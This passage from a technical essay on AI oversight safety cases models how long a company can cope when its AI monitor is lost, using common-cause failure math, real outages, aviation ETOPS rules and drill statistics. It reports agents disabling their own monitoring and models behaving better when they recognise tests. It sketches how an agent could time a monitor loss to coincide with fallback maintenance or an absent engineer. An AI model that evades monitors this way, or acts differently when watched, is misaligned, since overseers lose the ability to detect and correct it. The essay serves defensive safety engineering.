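| 02:02 | The battery fails three minutes early. The monitor has checked its last action, so the four hours begin. Thirty seconds later, a program at the agents' site raises the alarm. | The company detects the loss within one minute |
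| 02:03 | All 200 sessions have stopped and lost their permissions. They made about 20 code changes in the unmonitored minute. | The agent reaches a safe state within five minutes |
| 03:00 | A scheduled job tries to restart 40 sessions. The identity service refuses. | The safe state holds, and no shared cause defeats the safeguards |
| 04:00 | An engineer starts the generators by hand, and staff restore power one circuit at a time. | Restoration comes within four hours |
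| 05:00 | The monitor is running and catches a planted harmful action. Six reviewers start on the 20 changes, and other staff clear the queue. | Restoration comes within four hours |
| 05:30 | The review is complete. A manager approves new permissions for ten sessions. | Restoration comes within four hours |
| 06:02 | The deadline passes with 32 minutes to spare. | The claim as a whole |

The company meets its claim even though its generators and battery both did not work as expected. If it had also needed new circuit breakers, as Cloudflare did, it would probably have missed the deadline, but the agents would have stayed halted in the meantime.

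The outcome depends heavily on the third site. If the identity service had shared the monitor's battery, it would have failed at 02:02, before it could withdraw the agents' permissions. If the agents' site had still accepted the old passwords, the scheduled job would have restarted its 40 sessions at 03:00, and they would have made about 480 unmonitored changes by 05:00. The six reviewers would then have had 500 changes to review, including the original 20, and would have finished at about 07:45.

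## How shared causes make a calculated duration too short

The company in that invented outage coped with late generators and a weak battery because its identity service ran at a third site, but real safeguards often have more in common than their owners realise. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes two or more supposedly separate safeguards fail, as when the tsunami at Fukushima disabled the emergency power of five reactors.

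The formula for the required duration leaves out shared causes. If a single fire or software fault causes the loss, disables the fallback and delays the repair, the formula gives a duration that is much too short.

### The beta-factor model

The invented company in the earlier calculation lost its monitoring twice a year (λ = 2), had one fallback that failed once in 20 attempts (p = 0.05) and tolerated an F of 0.001 a year. Its restoration times were lognormal, with a median of one hour and a log standard deviation of 1.2, so it had to plan for 16 hours.

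Suppose the company adds a second fallback that is just as reliable. If the two fail independently, both fail in one loss out of 400 (0.05 × 0.05). Uncovered losses then happen once every 200 years instead of once every ten. The company can let one in five of these losses last longer than T, so the required duration falls to 2.7 hours.

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each fallback's failures comes from causes that strike all the copies at once, and that the rest are the fallback's own. Two fallbacks fail together if a shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail by itself:

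P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 0.1, the probability of a joint failure is 0.005 + 0.045², or about 0.007. Although only one failure in ten has a shared cause, joint failures are almost three times as common as they would be without shared causes, which account for 71% of them. The required duration rises to 5.8 hours.

In this model, adding copies also has limited benefit. Three independent fallbacks would all fail once in 8,000 losses, which the company could tolerate with no coping time. With β at 0.1, all three fail about once in 200 losses, because a shared cause disables all of them. The required duration is then 4.7 hours, only about an hour less than with two copies.

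### Where the values come from

Most published values describe equipment at nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on plants' reports of equipment failures that contributed to common-cause events. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) explain how analysts turn these events into numbers in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. Two analysts check each event, and outside experts do a final review. The analysts still have to judge how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures came and whether they had the same cause.

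Of 321 common-cause events between 1995 and 2005, only 32 completely disabled the group of components involved. This happened in 25 of 80 events in groups of two, but in only two of 59 events in groups of four. The beta-factor model can't represent partial failures of a group. According to PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models*, it includes only the failure of a single component and the failure of the whole group.

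The alpha-factor model estimates αₖ, the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail. The 1995–2005 data for groups of four give 97.9% for one component, 1.3% for two, and 0.4% each for three and for all four. A company that can manage with any one of four fallbacks loses its protection only when all four fail, which happens in 0.4% of failure events. Needing two of the four doubles the risk to 0.8%, because the company then loses its protection when either three or four fail.

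The two models count differently. When a pair of components fails together, α counts one event, while β counts two component failures. For a pair that always faces the same demands, the conversion is

β = 2α₂ ÷ (1 + α₂).

Nuclear data from 1980 to 1995 give an α₂ of 4.7%, which makes β about 9%. Data from 1995 to 2005 give an α₂ of 1.75%, which makes β about 3.4%. The required duration for the invented company is 5.6 hours with the earlier data and 4.0 hours with the later data.

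The analysts had moved the starting date forward several times because common-cause events had become much rarer since the early 1980s. Ma and colleagues also found that the laboratory's software had for years used different starting values from those in its latest reports. The software set α₂ at 4.1%, while the reports gave 2.6%. So β is uncertain by a factor of two or three even in an industry with decades of records.

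An AI developer can't simply borrow these figures, because they describe hardware such as pumps and diesel generators. Two copies of a monitoring program contain the same bugs. If bugs cause nearly all the failures, β is close to one, the second copy adds almost no protection, and the required duration goes back to 16 hours. The model also fits poorly when the fallbacks are of different kinds, such as an automatic halt and an on-call engineer, because they are not copies of each other. For those, the developer has to look for shared causes directly. Ma and colleagues' division of common-cause events into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other) would be a reasonable place to start.

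### When the shared cause also slows the repair

The beta-factor model raises the estimated frequency of uncovered losses but leaves their estimated length unchanged. Leaving the length unchanged is often too optimistic, because whatever disabled the fallbacks may also have damaged what engineers need for the repair.

Suppose that 5% of the company's losses, or one every ten years, disable the monitor and both fallbacks at once. These losses have a median restoration time of 12 hours, with the same spread as before. In the other 95%, the fallbacks fail independently and the median is still one hour. The yearly frequency of uncovered losses longer than T is the sum of the two kinds:

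F = 0.1 × P(Rₛ > T) + 1.9 × 0.0025 × P(R > T),

where Rₛ is the restoration time after a shared-cause loss and R is the time after any other. Setting F to 0.001 gives a T of about 196 hours, or just over eight days.

| Assumption about the two fallbacks | Chance that both fail in a given loss | Required duration |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.25% | 2.7 hours |
| β is 0.1 | 0.7% | 5.8 hours |
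| 5% of losses disable both, and repairs take no longer than usual | 5.2% | 17 hours |
| 5% of losses disable both, and those repairs have a 12-hour median | 5.2% | 196 hours |

In the third row, the company is slightly worse off than it was with one independent fallback. The slower repair then multiplies the duration, T, by almost 12, because T rises in proportion to the median under a lognormal distribution. With the slower repair, ordinary losses hardly affect T.

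The company could easily miss this problem, because there is an 82% chance that two years of records would include no shared-cause loss. It would then calculate 2.7 hours, even though its log was accurate. Testing the fallbacks one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, since such tests measure how often each one fails, not how often they fail together. Under the sample claim for a coding agent, shared causes could defeat the safeguards in two losses out of 1,000, but here they do so in 50.

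If a company in this position halved the median restoration time for shared-cause losses, the required duration would fall from 196 hours to 98. Halving the frequency of those losses would reduce it only to 141 hours, and even making them ten times rarer would leave it at 56.

### Three large outages

Three outages in 2025 show how much a shared cause can delay a repair.

On 28 April, Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity load in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The expert panel's final report, published by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Power stations normally make up for one another's failures, but here they dropped out one after another as the voltage rose.

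Grid operators then had to perform a black start, starting power stations without any outside supply and connecting them piece by piece. Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts failed and that certain lines kept tripping. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. The black start was necessary only because everything had failed together. If just a few power stations had failed, the rest of the grid could have supplied the power to restart them.

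According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, no earlier blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid had involved this kind of cascade. An analyst estimating its frequency from past blackouts there would have had no examples to use.

The second outage began at 8:20 p.m. on 26 September, when fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert* reports that the fire started in an uninterruptible power supply battery that was past its recommended life of ten years. Equipment meant to protect the computers from a power loss therefore caused one. In the formula, such a battery appears only as a fallback that reduces p, but this one also increased λ.

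The fire destroyed all 384 of the power supply's lithium-ion batteries. About 33 hours after the fire began, engineers restored the air conditioning that the computers depend on, but by then they had restarted little more than half of the network equipment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems*. At noon on 29 September, 62 of the 647 affected systems were working. The fire had completely destroyed 96 others, and officials expected moving these to another city to take four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and Setup*. Almost four weeks after the fire, 450 of 709 disrupted services were back, by the count in w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

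The third outage, on 19 and 20 October, hit the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. It lasted more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The cause was a race condition in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* reports that the software wrote an empty or incorrect address record for DynamoDB in that region.

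Many other AWS services use DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) lists launching new servers among the impaired functions, so customers who planned to start a replacement server in the same region might have been unable to do so. Kanaries' *When us‑east‑1 Sneezes* also lists sign-in and the service that issues temporary passwords. Akamai, which sells competing services, writes that some repair tools were unreachable or showed outdated information, and that instructions for switching over manually assumed access to AWS interfaces that had failed.

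It is less clear why the repair took so long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that AWS's summary did not address this. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that AWS had lost experienced staff and their knowledge, but Akamai's account would explain much of the delay even if every expert had stayed.

All three outages lasted more than twice as long as the 5.8 hours that the beta-factor model gave for the invented company. Only the outage caused by the Korean fire lasted longer than 196 hours. These cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they don't show how often such events happen. They do suggest that a 12-hour median isn't exaggerated, as do the Uptime Institute's figures for publicly reported outages.

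AWS's list of its major incidents, which has summaries of 18 events since 2011, gives a rough idea of how often they happen at one provider. Judging by the titles, eleven of the events were in AWS's eastern US region, or about three every four years. If each of those eleven had disabled a company's monitor and both its fallbacks, shared-cause losses would be about seven times as common as in the worked example. But several of the summaries cover only one or two services, so a company's own rate depends on which services its safeguards use.

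### What agents, monitors and fallbacks share

A shared dependency can make an AI system safer. If an agent and its monitor run on the same server and the server fails, both stop, so the agent does not act unmonitored. A renewal timer deliberately creates such a dependency. The dangerous dependencies are those shared by the monitor and the fallbacks but not by the agent.

An outage in a cloud region can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose a company runs its agents on its own computers and rents space in one cloud region for the monitor, the alert system and the remote stop command. An outage in that region would disable all three and leave the agents running. Moving the agents into the same region wouldn't necessarily help. In an outage like the one in October 2025, agents on servers already running might keep going while engineers struggled to start a replacement for a crashed monitor.

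A failed login service can lock engineers out of the halt control, and it may also block the monitor's alerts and the repair instructions. The company may consider all three separate safeguards because different teams maintain them.

A monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews if both come from the same model family. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system in which one of OpenAI's models reviews the work of the company's own agents. Suppose such a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions that staff plant as a test. The agent's real mistakes could be harder to catch, because they are actions that a similar model has already judged acceptable. If the monitor misses half of them, its true failure rate is ten times what the test suggested. A second monitor from the same family would probably miss many of the same mistakes.

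When an agent and its monitor share a model, text written to mislead the agent could also mislead the monitor, and a faulty update to the model could weaken both at the same time. These failures would not appear in an outage log because nothing has to crash for them to happen.

Even well-separated technical safeguards may alert the same people. In the OpenAI system, possible problems go to members of two teams, one for safety and one for security. That is enough staff for one alarm at a time, but a large outage sets off many. Suppose a cloud failure triggers 40 alarms, each taking an engineer 15 minutes. Four engineers need two and a half hours to clear them, and if nobody has marked the alarm for the failed AI monitor as urgent, they may reach it last. Response times measured on ordinary nights would not include such a delay.

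Finally, the engineers may need AI to carry out the repair. If they normally diagnose faults with a coding agent, and the company halts all its agents whenever the monitor is down, they lose the tool they would use to fix the monitor. If repairs take three times as long without it, the required duration also triples. The engineers would be tempted to exempt the repair agent from the halt, but that agent would then be working unmonitored with access to the monitoring system. It is safer to make sure that staff can restore the monitor without AI, and to calculate the duration using times from repairs done without it.

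### When the AI causes the loss

An AI agent can itself cause a loss of oversight, power or compute, and what it does may depend on its instructions, the task and the state of the safeguards. An ordinary power cut, by contrast, is no more likely because a monitor's backup is out of service.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had switched off safety alerts or removed monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it was still studying whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A Financial Times report blamed an AI tool for a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the cause was user error in setting access controls and that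 the outage affected only one service in one region.

If the innocent explanations are right, a developer can still estimate a failure rate, but it has to be per task instead of per year. Suppose one coding task in 100,000 ends with an agent disabling its monitor by mistake. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would lose a monitor every ten days on average, compared with twice a year from ordinary faults. Doubling the agents' workload would double how often this happens, and a new model or a differently worded instruction could change the frequency immediately, so five years of outage records from earlier models would be of little use.

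Amazon fairly points out that any tool or person could have made the same mistake. Human engineers also disable safeguards by accident, and nuclear analysts include human error among their causes of common failures. But hundreds of copies of one model may respond to an ambiguous instruction in the same way on the same day, which hundreds of engineers probably wouldn't do.

If an agent is trying to avoid oversight, the failure rates no longer predict much. Suppose a fallback is out of service for maintenance 1% of the time, so that one in 100 accidental losses of monitoring coincides with maintenance. An agent that can read the maintenance calendar and disable the monitor could make them coincide every time, raising p from 0.01 to 1 without any change in the equipment. It could also choose a night when the only engineer who understands the monitor is on holiday, so the restoration time would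 be among the longest in the distribution.

In that case λ, p and R all depend on what the agent wants and knows. No value of β corrects for this, because β is also an average over accidents.

A developer can keep using the formula for accidental losses and treat losses caused by the agent separately. For those, it should assume that the loss happens and that every safeguard the agent can reach fails with it. A timer on a separate machine may still count if no agent can read its signing key, but a halt command that depends on a file the agent can edit should not. If no safeguard remains, the coping time for a deliberate loss is no longer than the agent's time to harm.

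### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is diversity, which means using safeguards that work in different ways. A weaker safeguard of a different kind can reduce risk more than a second copy of a good one. With β at 0.1, the invented company's two identical fallbacks both fail in 0.7% of losses. If the company replaces one with a different design that fails twice as often but shares no causes of failure with the other, both fail in 0.5% of losses (0.05 × 0.1), and the required duration falls from 5.8 hours to 4.7. The advantage disappears if an overlooked shared cause disables both in more than about one loss in 400.

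For an AI developer, diversity might mean a monitor built on another company's model, or a few fixed rules that block certain actions without using a model. Fixed rules miss a lot, but they are unlikely to miss the same things as a language model. The drawback is that staff have to maintain and understand two systems. Diversity also doesn't protect against a cause that both designs are exposed to. The plants that tripped suddenly in the Iberian blackout included wind, solar and solar-thermal plants, which generate power in different ways but were all connected to the same grid.

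Physical separation protects against fires, floods and power cuts if the sites are farther apart than the event reaches. It would have helped greatly in Daejeon, where w.media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025) identified disaster recovery as one of the main lessons. But the second site also has to be ready to take over. South Korea could move the destroyed systems to another city, but the move was expected to take four weeks. A second copy that was already running could have taken over much sooner.

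Separate buildings protect much less against faults in shared software. Many AWS customers spread their systems over several data centres within a region, but Akamai argues that even good designs of this kind offer no protection when one of the provider's basic services fails. Using two regions or two providers would be safer, provided the two sites don't share a login service or receive the same faulty update within minutes of each other.

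Neither remedy shows a developer which shared causes it has overlooked. Stress scenarios can help with that. The developer picks an event, assumes that it has happened, and works out which safeguards would fail, which would remain and how long recovery would take with the staff and tools still available. The scenarios need no probabilities. For the company with the coding agent, the results might look like this:

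| Invented scenario | What fails together | What still stops the agents | Time to restore and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region fails | Monitor, alerts and remote halt | Renewal timer at the agents' site | 20 hours |
| Faulty update to the shared model | Both AI monitors, with no alarm | Fixed rules, for the actions they cover | 3 days after discovery |
| Login service fails | Staff access to the halt and the repair instructions | Renewal timer, or an engineer who disconnects the network by hand | 2 days |
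| Fire at the monitoring site | Monitor, its records and its spare parts | Renewal timer | 4 weeks |

The second scenario, the faulty update, is the most worrying, although it isn't the longest. In the other three, something stops the agents completely, so the company can take its time over the repair. After the faulty update, the agents keep working, the fixed rules cover only some of what they might do, and the three-day restoration doesn't begin until somebody notices the fault. A company that ranked its scenarios only by restoration time would prioritize the fire over the faulty update.

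The developer can then set the required duration by the worst credible shared event, which here lasts four weeks. This avoids estimating λ, p or β, and it suits a developer with short records. It also resembles what American regulators did after Fukushima, when they told plant owners to stop relying on an estimate of when power would return.

The weakness of this approach is that people can misjudge which scenarios are credible. The Iberian cascade was the first of its kind, and American regulators once left floods out of their blackout rule because they thought floods were an unlikely cause. People who have run a system for years without a disaster may not be the best judges of what could happen to it, so a developer would do well to have outsiders choose some of the scenarios. The formula is still useful as a check. If it gives a longer duration than the worst scenario, either the estimates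 are too pessimistic or the scenarios are too mild, and the developer should use the longer figure until it knows which.

For the coding agent, a required duration of four weeks is expensive but not especially dangerous. The company loses a month of the agents' work, but they can stay halted that long if no scheduled job restarts them. Four weeks is much harder to manage for the model that guards a hospital network. In the earlier example, three practised analysts with a filter could keep up with the alerts until they needed relief. Keeping three on duty day and night takes 504 working hours a week, or about 13 full-time staff, and few hospitals have that many spare analysts. A hospital without them needs to reduce the chance that a four-week outage leaves it without help, for instance by keeping a second model from another supplier ready at another site.

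## How a duration is tested, extended and withdrawn

Engineers can estimate by calculation how long a system will stay safe, but they need tests and service records to show whether it does. Aviation regulators have relied on both kinds of evidence since the 1970s, when they began to let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as engines became more reliable.

### How airlines earn a longer diversion

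If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails over an ocean, the crew has to fly to an airport on the remaining engine. The time this takes is called the diversion time. American rules normally keep these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, and flights that go farther away come under rules called ETOPS (extended operations). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). The 2007 rule allows more than 180 minutes on some routes.

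A longer diversion time requires a lower rate of engine shutdowns in flight. The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the maximum rates, and the copy that CustomsMobile checked on 2 September 2026 still includes those for 120 and 180 minutes.

| Permitted diversion time | Most shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 engine-hours |
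| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

The rate is a 12-month average across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. Together, these aircraft must normally have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours, about what 34 twin-engine aircraft log in a year at ten hours a day. Under the guidance that preceded the 2007 rule, an airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly up to 180.

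At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine fails during a three-hour diversion is 0.02 ÷ 1,000 × 3, or about 6 in 100,000. This assumes the engines fail independently. But the remaining engine has to work harder, and both engines burn fuel from the same supplier and may have had the same mechanic. *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, allows for the extra work by doubling the rate, which gives 12 in 100,000. It makes no similar allowance for shared causes, although it acknowledges that most engine-related accidents come from shared causes, human error and other events outside the model. If one shutdown in 100 had a cause that also stopped the other engine before landing, the chance of losing the second engine after the first would be at least 1 in 100, more than 160 times the original 6 in 100,000.

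EASA's formula for the chance per flight hour of losing both engines for unrelated reasons is

p = 2 × C(T − t) × Mt ÷ T,

where T is the planned length of the flight and t is the diversion time, both in hours. C is the shutdown rate in normal cruise, which EASA takes as half the overall rate, and M is the rate for the engine left running alone, which it takes as double. For a 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion and an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, p is one in a billion. Because the overall rate enters twice, halving it makes the double failure four times rarer. This is why a better shutdown record can justify a much longer diversion.

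The FAA fixed the engine failure rate at 0.01 for diversions longer than 180 minutes to make engine failure so unlikely that some other system would set the maximum time. The cargo fire suppression system, for instance, has to last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. The agency also cites a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If the aircraft lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, it would have to descend to a low altitude, where its fuel would not carry it as far, and it could reach neither its origin nor its destination, a problem that extra engines would not solve. An AI developer could similarly overlook a limit by extending an agent's duration because its monitor seldom fails, without checking whether the identity service lasts as long.

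A developer could copy the stepwise approach by approving one hour at first, and extending this to four hours only after a year in which it handled every loss within the hour. Rewarding a good record may also improve it. Before ETOPS began, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or less.

Few AI models stay in use long enough to build such a record. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer can replace service experience with design analysis and demanding tests, an option the FAA introduced with the Boeing 777. The tests include full-length flights with full-length diversions and the worst equipment failures likely to occur in service.

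### What clean tests can show

Suppose a safeguard fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3 ÷ n. It is just under 0.05 after 59 passes in a row and just under 0.01 after 299.

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same limits to 93 and 473, respectively. The developer should decide before testing how many failures it will accept, because continuing until the results look good makes a misleading pass more likely. If engineers repair the fault and want to claim a clean record for the repaired system, they have to restart the count of trials.

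The formula covers only what happens during a trial. Suppose a company runs 1,000 one-hour drills without a failure and wants to claim 20 hours. If the chance of failure were the same in every hour, the drills would support a failure probability of about 6% over 20 hours. But the agents' logs might fill their disk after 16 hours, or a password might expire after 12. The system would then fail in every outage that lasted that long, and no number of one-hour drills would reveal the problem. Fifty 20-hour drills take the same 1,000 hours and support the same 6%, without any assumption about how the risk changes from hour to hour.

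EASA combines short and long trials when it tests engines for new aircraft. The engine goes through 3,000 cycles of starting, flying and stopping, with its rotors unbalanced so that it vibrates like a worn one. It also makes three simulated diversions of the maximum length, the last within 100 cycles of the end, when the engine is most worn.

Trials may also be less independent than they look. If staff run every drill on a quiet Tuesday morning, 300 drills may provide little more evidence than ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that the results are independent. If the software certainly contains faults, a very long run of successes can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence in a low failure rate, because the run also makes it more likely that each trial just repeats the last.

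If the software might be free of faults, more successes never reduce confidence, but there is a ceiling of

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − b)φ).

Here θ is the initial probability that the software has no faults, b is the highest failure probability the assessor will accept, and φ is the probability that results tend to repeat. With θ at 50%, φ at 5% and b at one in 10,000, confidence cannot exceed 91%, however many tests succeed. To raise that limit, the developer has to vary the tests, for example by holding drills at night, under full load and with different staff.

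### Inferring future safety from past operation

Real losses also provide evidence. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have studied how much confidence a period of safe operation justifies in the next one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method for driverless cars, "confidence bootstrapping", in its summary of related research. An operator expands its service in stages, and at each stage calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. The early stages expose few people to risk, and the bound rises as safe operation accumulates.

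A simple calculation of this kind begins with what the design evidence supports. Suppose a company gives a 50% chance that its halt mechanism has no fault that could make it fail. If there is a fault, the company assumes the failure rate q that makes its prediction worst. After n losses without a failure, the chance that the next m also go well is at least the lowest value, over all q, of

(0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)ⁿ).

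After 100 losses without a failure, the company can be at least 97% confident that the next ten will also pass without one, but only 83% confident about the next 100. If it had initially put the chance of no fault at 90%, it could be 97% confident about the next 100 too. The record therefore supports a short extension better than a long one, and each successful extension helps to justify another.

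The result depends heavily on the initial belief, which the company has to defend. A belief of 50% might be reasonable for a small timer program that engineers can check line by line, but it would be hard to justify for a language model. The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past, which may not hold for an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

### A test programme for the coding agent

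The imaginary company with the coding agent claims it will detect a loss within one minute, halt its agents within five and restore oversight within four hours. Its drills could combine the following steps.

| Step | What staff do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the monitoring link | Block the monitor's connection without warning while agents are in the middle of tasks | Detection takes more than one minute, or any agent is still acting after five |
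| Withhold the human reply | Let the alarm reach the on-call engineers, who do not answer | The halt waits for a reply |
| Remove power from one site | Switch off everything at the monitoring site, including its batteries | A safeguard at another site stops working |
| Run to the full duration | Leave oversight off for at least four hours, through a shift change and the scheduled jobs | An agent restarts or regains a permission |
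| Restore | Restart the system and review the gap, which contains a harmful change that staff planted | An agent resumes too early, or the reviewers miss the change |

The company needs two kinds of drill because staff have to begin the repair at once to time it, but have to leave the monitor off to find out whether halted agents stay halted.

Switching off oversight for a drill creates the danger that oversight is meant to prevent, so the company should start with a sealed copy of its system, then use a few live agents and eventually all 200. Throughout, a separate observer that the agents can't detect should record what they do and be able to stop them. The company should not count a drill as a success if this observer had to step in.

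Running 59 four-hour drills one after another would take about ten days, and running 299 would take 50. A fire at the monitoring site might require a duration of four weeks, and 59 full-length drills would then take four and a half years. The company could instead run one or two full-length drills and many short ones that test particular dates within the four weeks. Setting the clock forward on a copy of the system would reveal passwords that expire in the third week, but it wouldn't show whether the staff would be exhausted by then.

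Cloud companies have for years deliberately caused failures in their own systems as practice. Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud, uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In larger exercises, Netflix moves its traffic out of a whole cloud region. When Amazon's DynamoDB database service failed in one region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited these exercises.

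Cloudflare's 2023 outage, described earlier, shows the danger of an incomplete drill, because the site that failed was the only main site the company had never switched off completely.

AI developers have published much less about drills in which they remove oversight. The closest result may be from an accidental test at OpenAI in September 2026. The company expected a training run to stop automatically, but it kept going until someone ended it by hand. A planned drill might have found that fault before the model reached the internet.

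### When the model recognises the drill

Unlike a backup generator, an AI model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the model's belief that it was being tested changed its behaviour, because the researchers altered that belief directly.

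A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs of unwritten suspicion in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8%. When the company suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to models' internal activity. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from that access, but its conclusion follows fairly naturally from the results. None of these experiments was an outage drill, so the size of the effect in a drill is unknown.

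As a rough calculation, suppose an agent recognises four drills in five and always behaves well in those. Then only about 60 of 299 clean drills are evidence of how it behaves in a real outage, and they support an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate instead of 1%. If it recognises every drill, none of them are evidence of how it behaves in a real outage.

The same drills can still provide strong evidence about the halt. If a timer on another machine withdraws the agent's permissions, the agent's beliefs don't affect whether the timer works. The developer should rely on the drills as evidence about the timer, the alarms and the repair, but assume the worst about what the agent does in the minutes before it stops. The developer can also make drills harder to recognise by running them during ordinary work and removing any clue that wouldn't be present in a real outage.

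### When the model changes

An update can make old evidence misleading even if every drill was realistic. OpenAI found this with its long-running model, which passed its tests but then failed in ways they had not captured. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it will reassess a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, and it gives further training as a possible reason.

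Aviation regulators let some evidence carry over between similar engines. For an engine derived from one already approved for ETOPS, EASA normally asks for 50,000 engine-hours of service instead of 100,000. The exact figure depends on how much the two engines have in common, including their rotating parts, controls and connections to the aircraft. AI developers have no comparable measure of similarity between models. Two models can share almost all their parameters and still respond differently when they lose a monitor.

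According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed how safe operation before a change can support claims about the period after it, if one can assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption is risky for AI, because a new model that is better at writing code may, for the same reason, be better at escaping its sandbox.

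The developer can sort its evidence by what it depends on. Drills of a timer that never consults the model remain valid after an update. Estimates of review time need checking, because the new model may write more code per hour. The developer should gather evidence about how the agent behaves when unwatched from scratch. If the company changes its model every two months and holds one drill a week, it will have about nine drills per model, enough to support a claim that the failure probability is at most 28%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take a drill nearly every day.

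### Shortening or withdrawing the duration

A safety case should specify in advance which events reopen the claim, because staff will be under pressure to explain an event away after it happens. For the coding agent, the company might choose the following events:

| Trigger | What it undermines | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Evidence of how the agent behaves before it stops | Return to the shortest approved duration until staff have repeated the drills |
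| New permission | The estimate of time to harm | Recalculate before granting the permission |
| Missed drill | Evidence that the safeguards still work | Shorten the duration after one missed drill and suspend the agent after two |
| Worse outage record | The assumption that the required duration covers nearly all losses | Recalculate, and restrict the agent if it can't cope for the new duration |

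A new model, a new permission or a missed drill reduces how long the company can claim the agent will stay safe, while a worse outage record increases how long the agent needs to stay safe. In any of these cases, the company may have to reduce what the agent does, much as an airline that loses its 180-minute approval has to choose routes closer to airports.

Outage records are hard to use as a trigger when outages are rare. Suppose the company normally loses monitoring twice a year. If it reopens the claim whenever it has two losses in a quarter, chance alone will cause a review about once every three years. If it waits for three, a false alarm will come only about once every 17 years, but the company will miss a fourfold rise in the loss rate in two quarters out of three. The two-loss trigger is better if it leads only to a review.

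Small airlines have the same problem: the FAA calculates that a single shutdown could put an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft over the 0.01 limit for a whole year. The FAA therefore doesn't revoke approval solely because of a high rate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline must look for shared causes and systematic errors throughout its operation if its rate exceeds 0.05 for diversions up to 120 minutes, or 0.03 for longer ones up to 207 minutes. If the FAA finds such a problem, it may shorten the permitted time or withdraw approval until the airline has fixed it.

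Europe is stricter with aircraft that have no service record, the closest match to a new AI model. EASA's *Chapter I General Considerations* warns that one serious event could lead to immediate withdrawal. For a lesser problem, the manufacturer must have a plan approved within 30 days.

These rules depend on someone having the authority to shorten the duration. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' public documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can scale it back. Developers may have such a person internally, but a safety case should still name that person and let them act before the investigation is complete.

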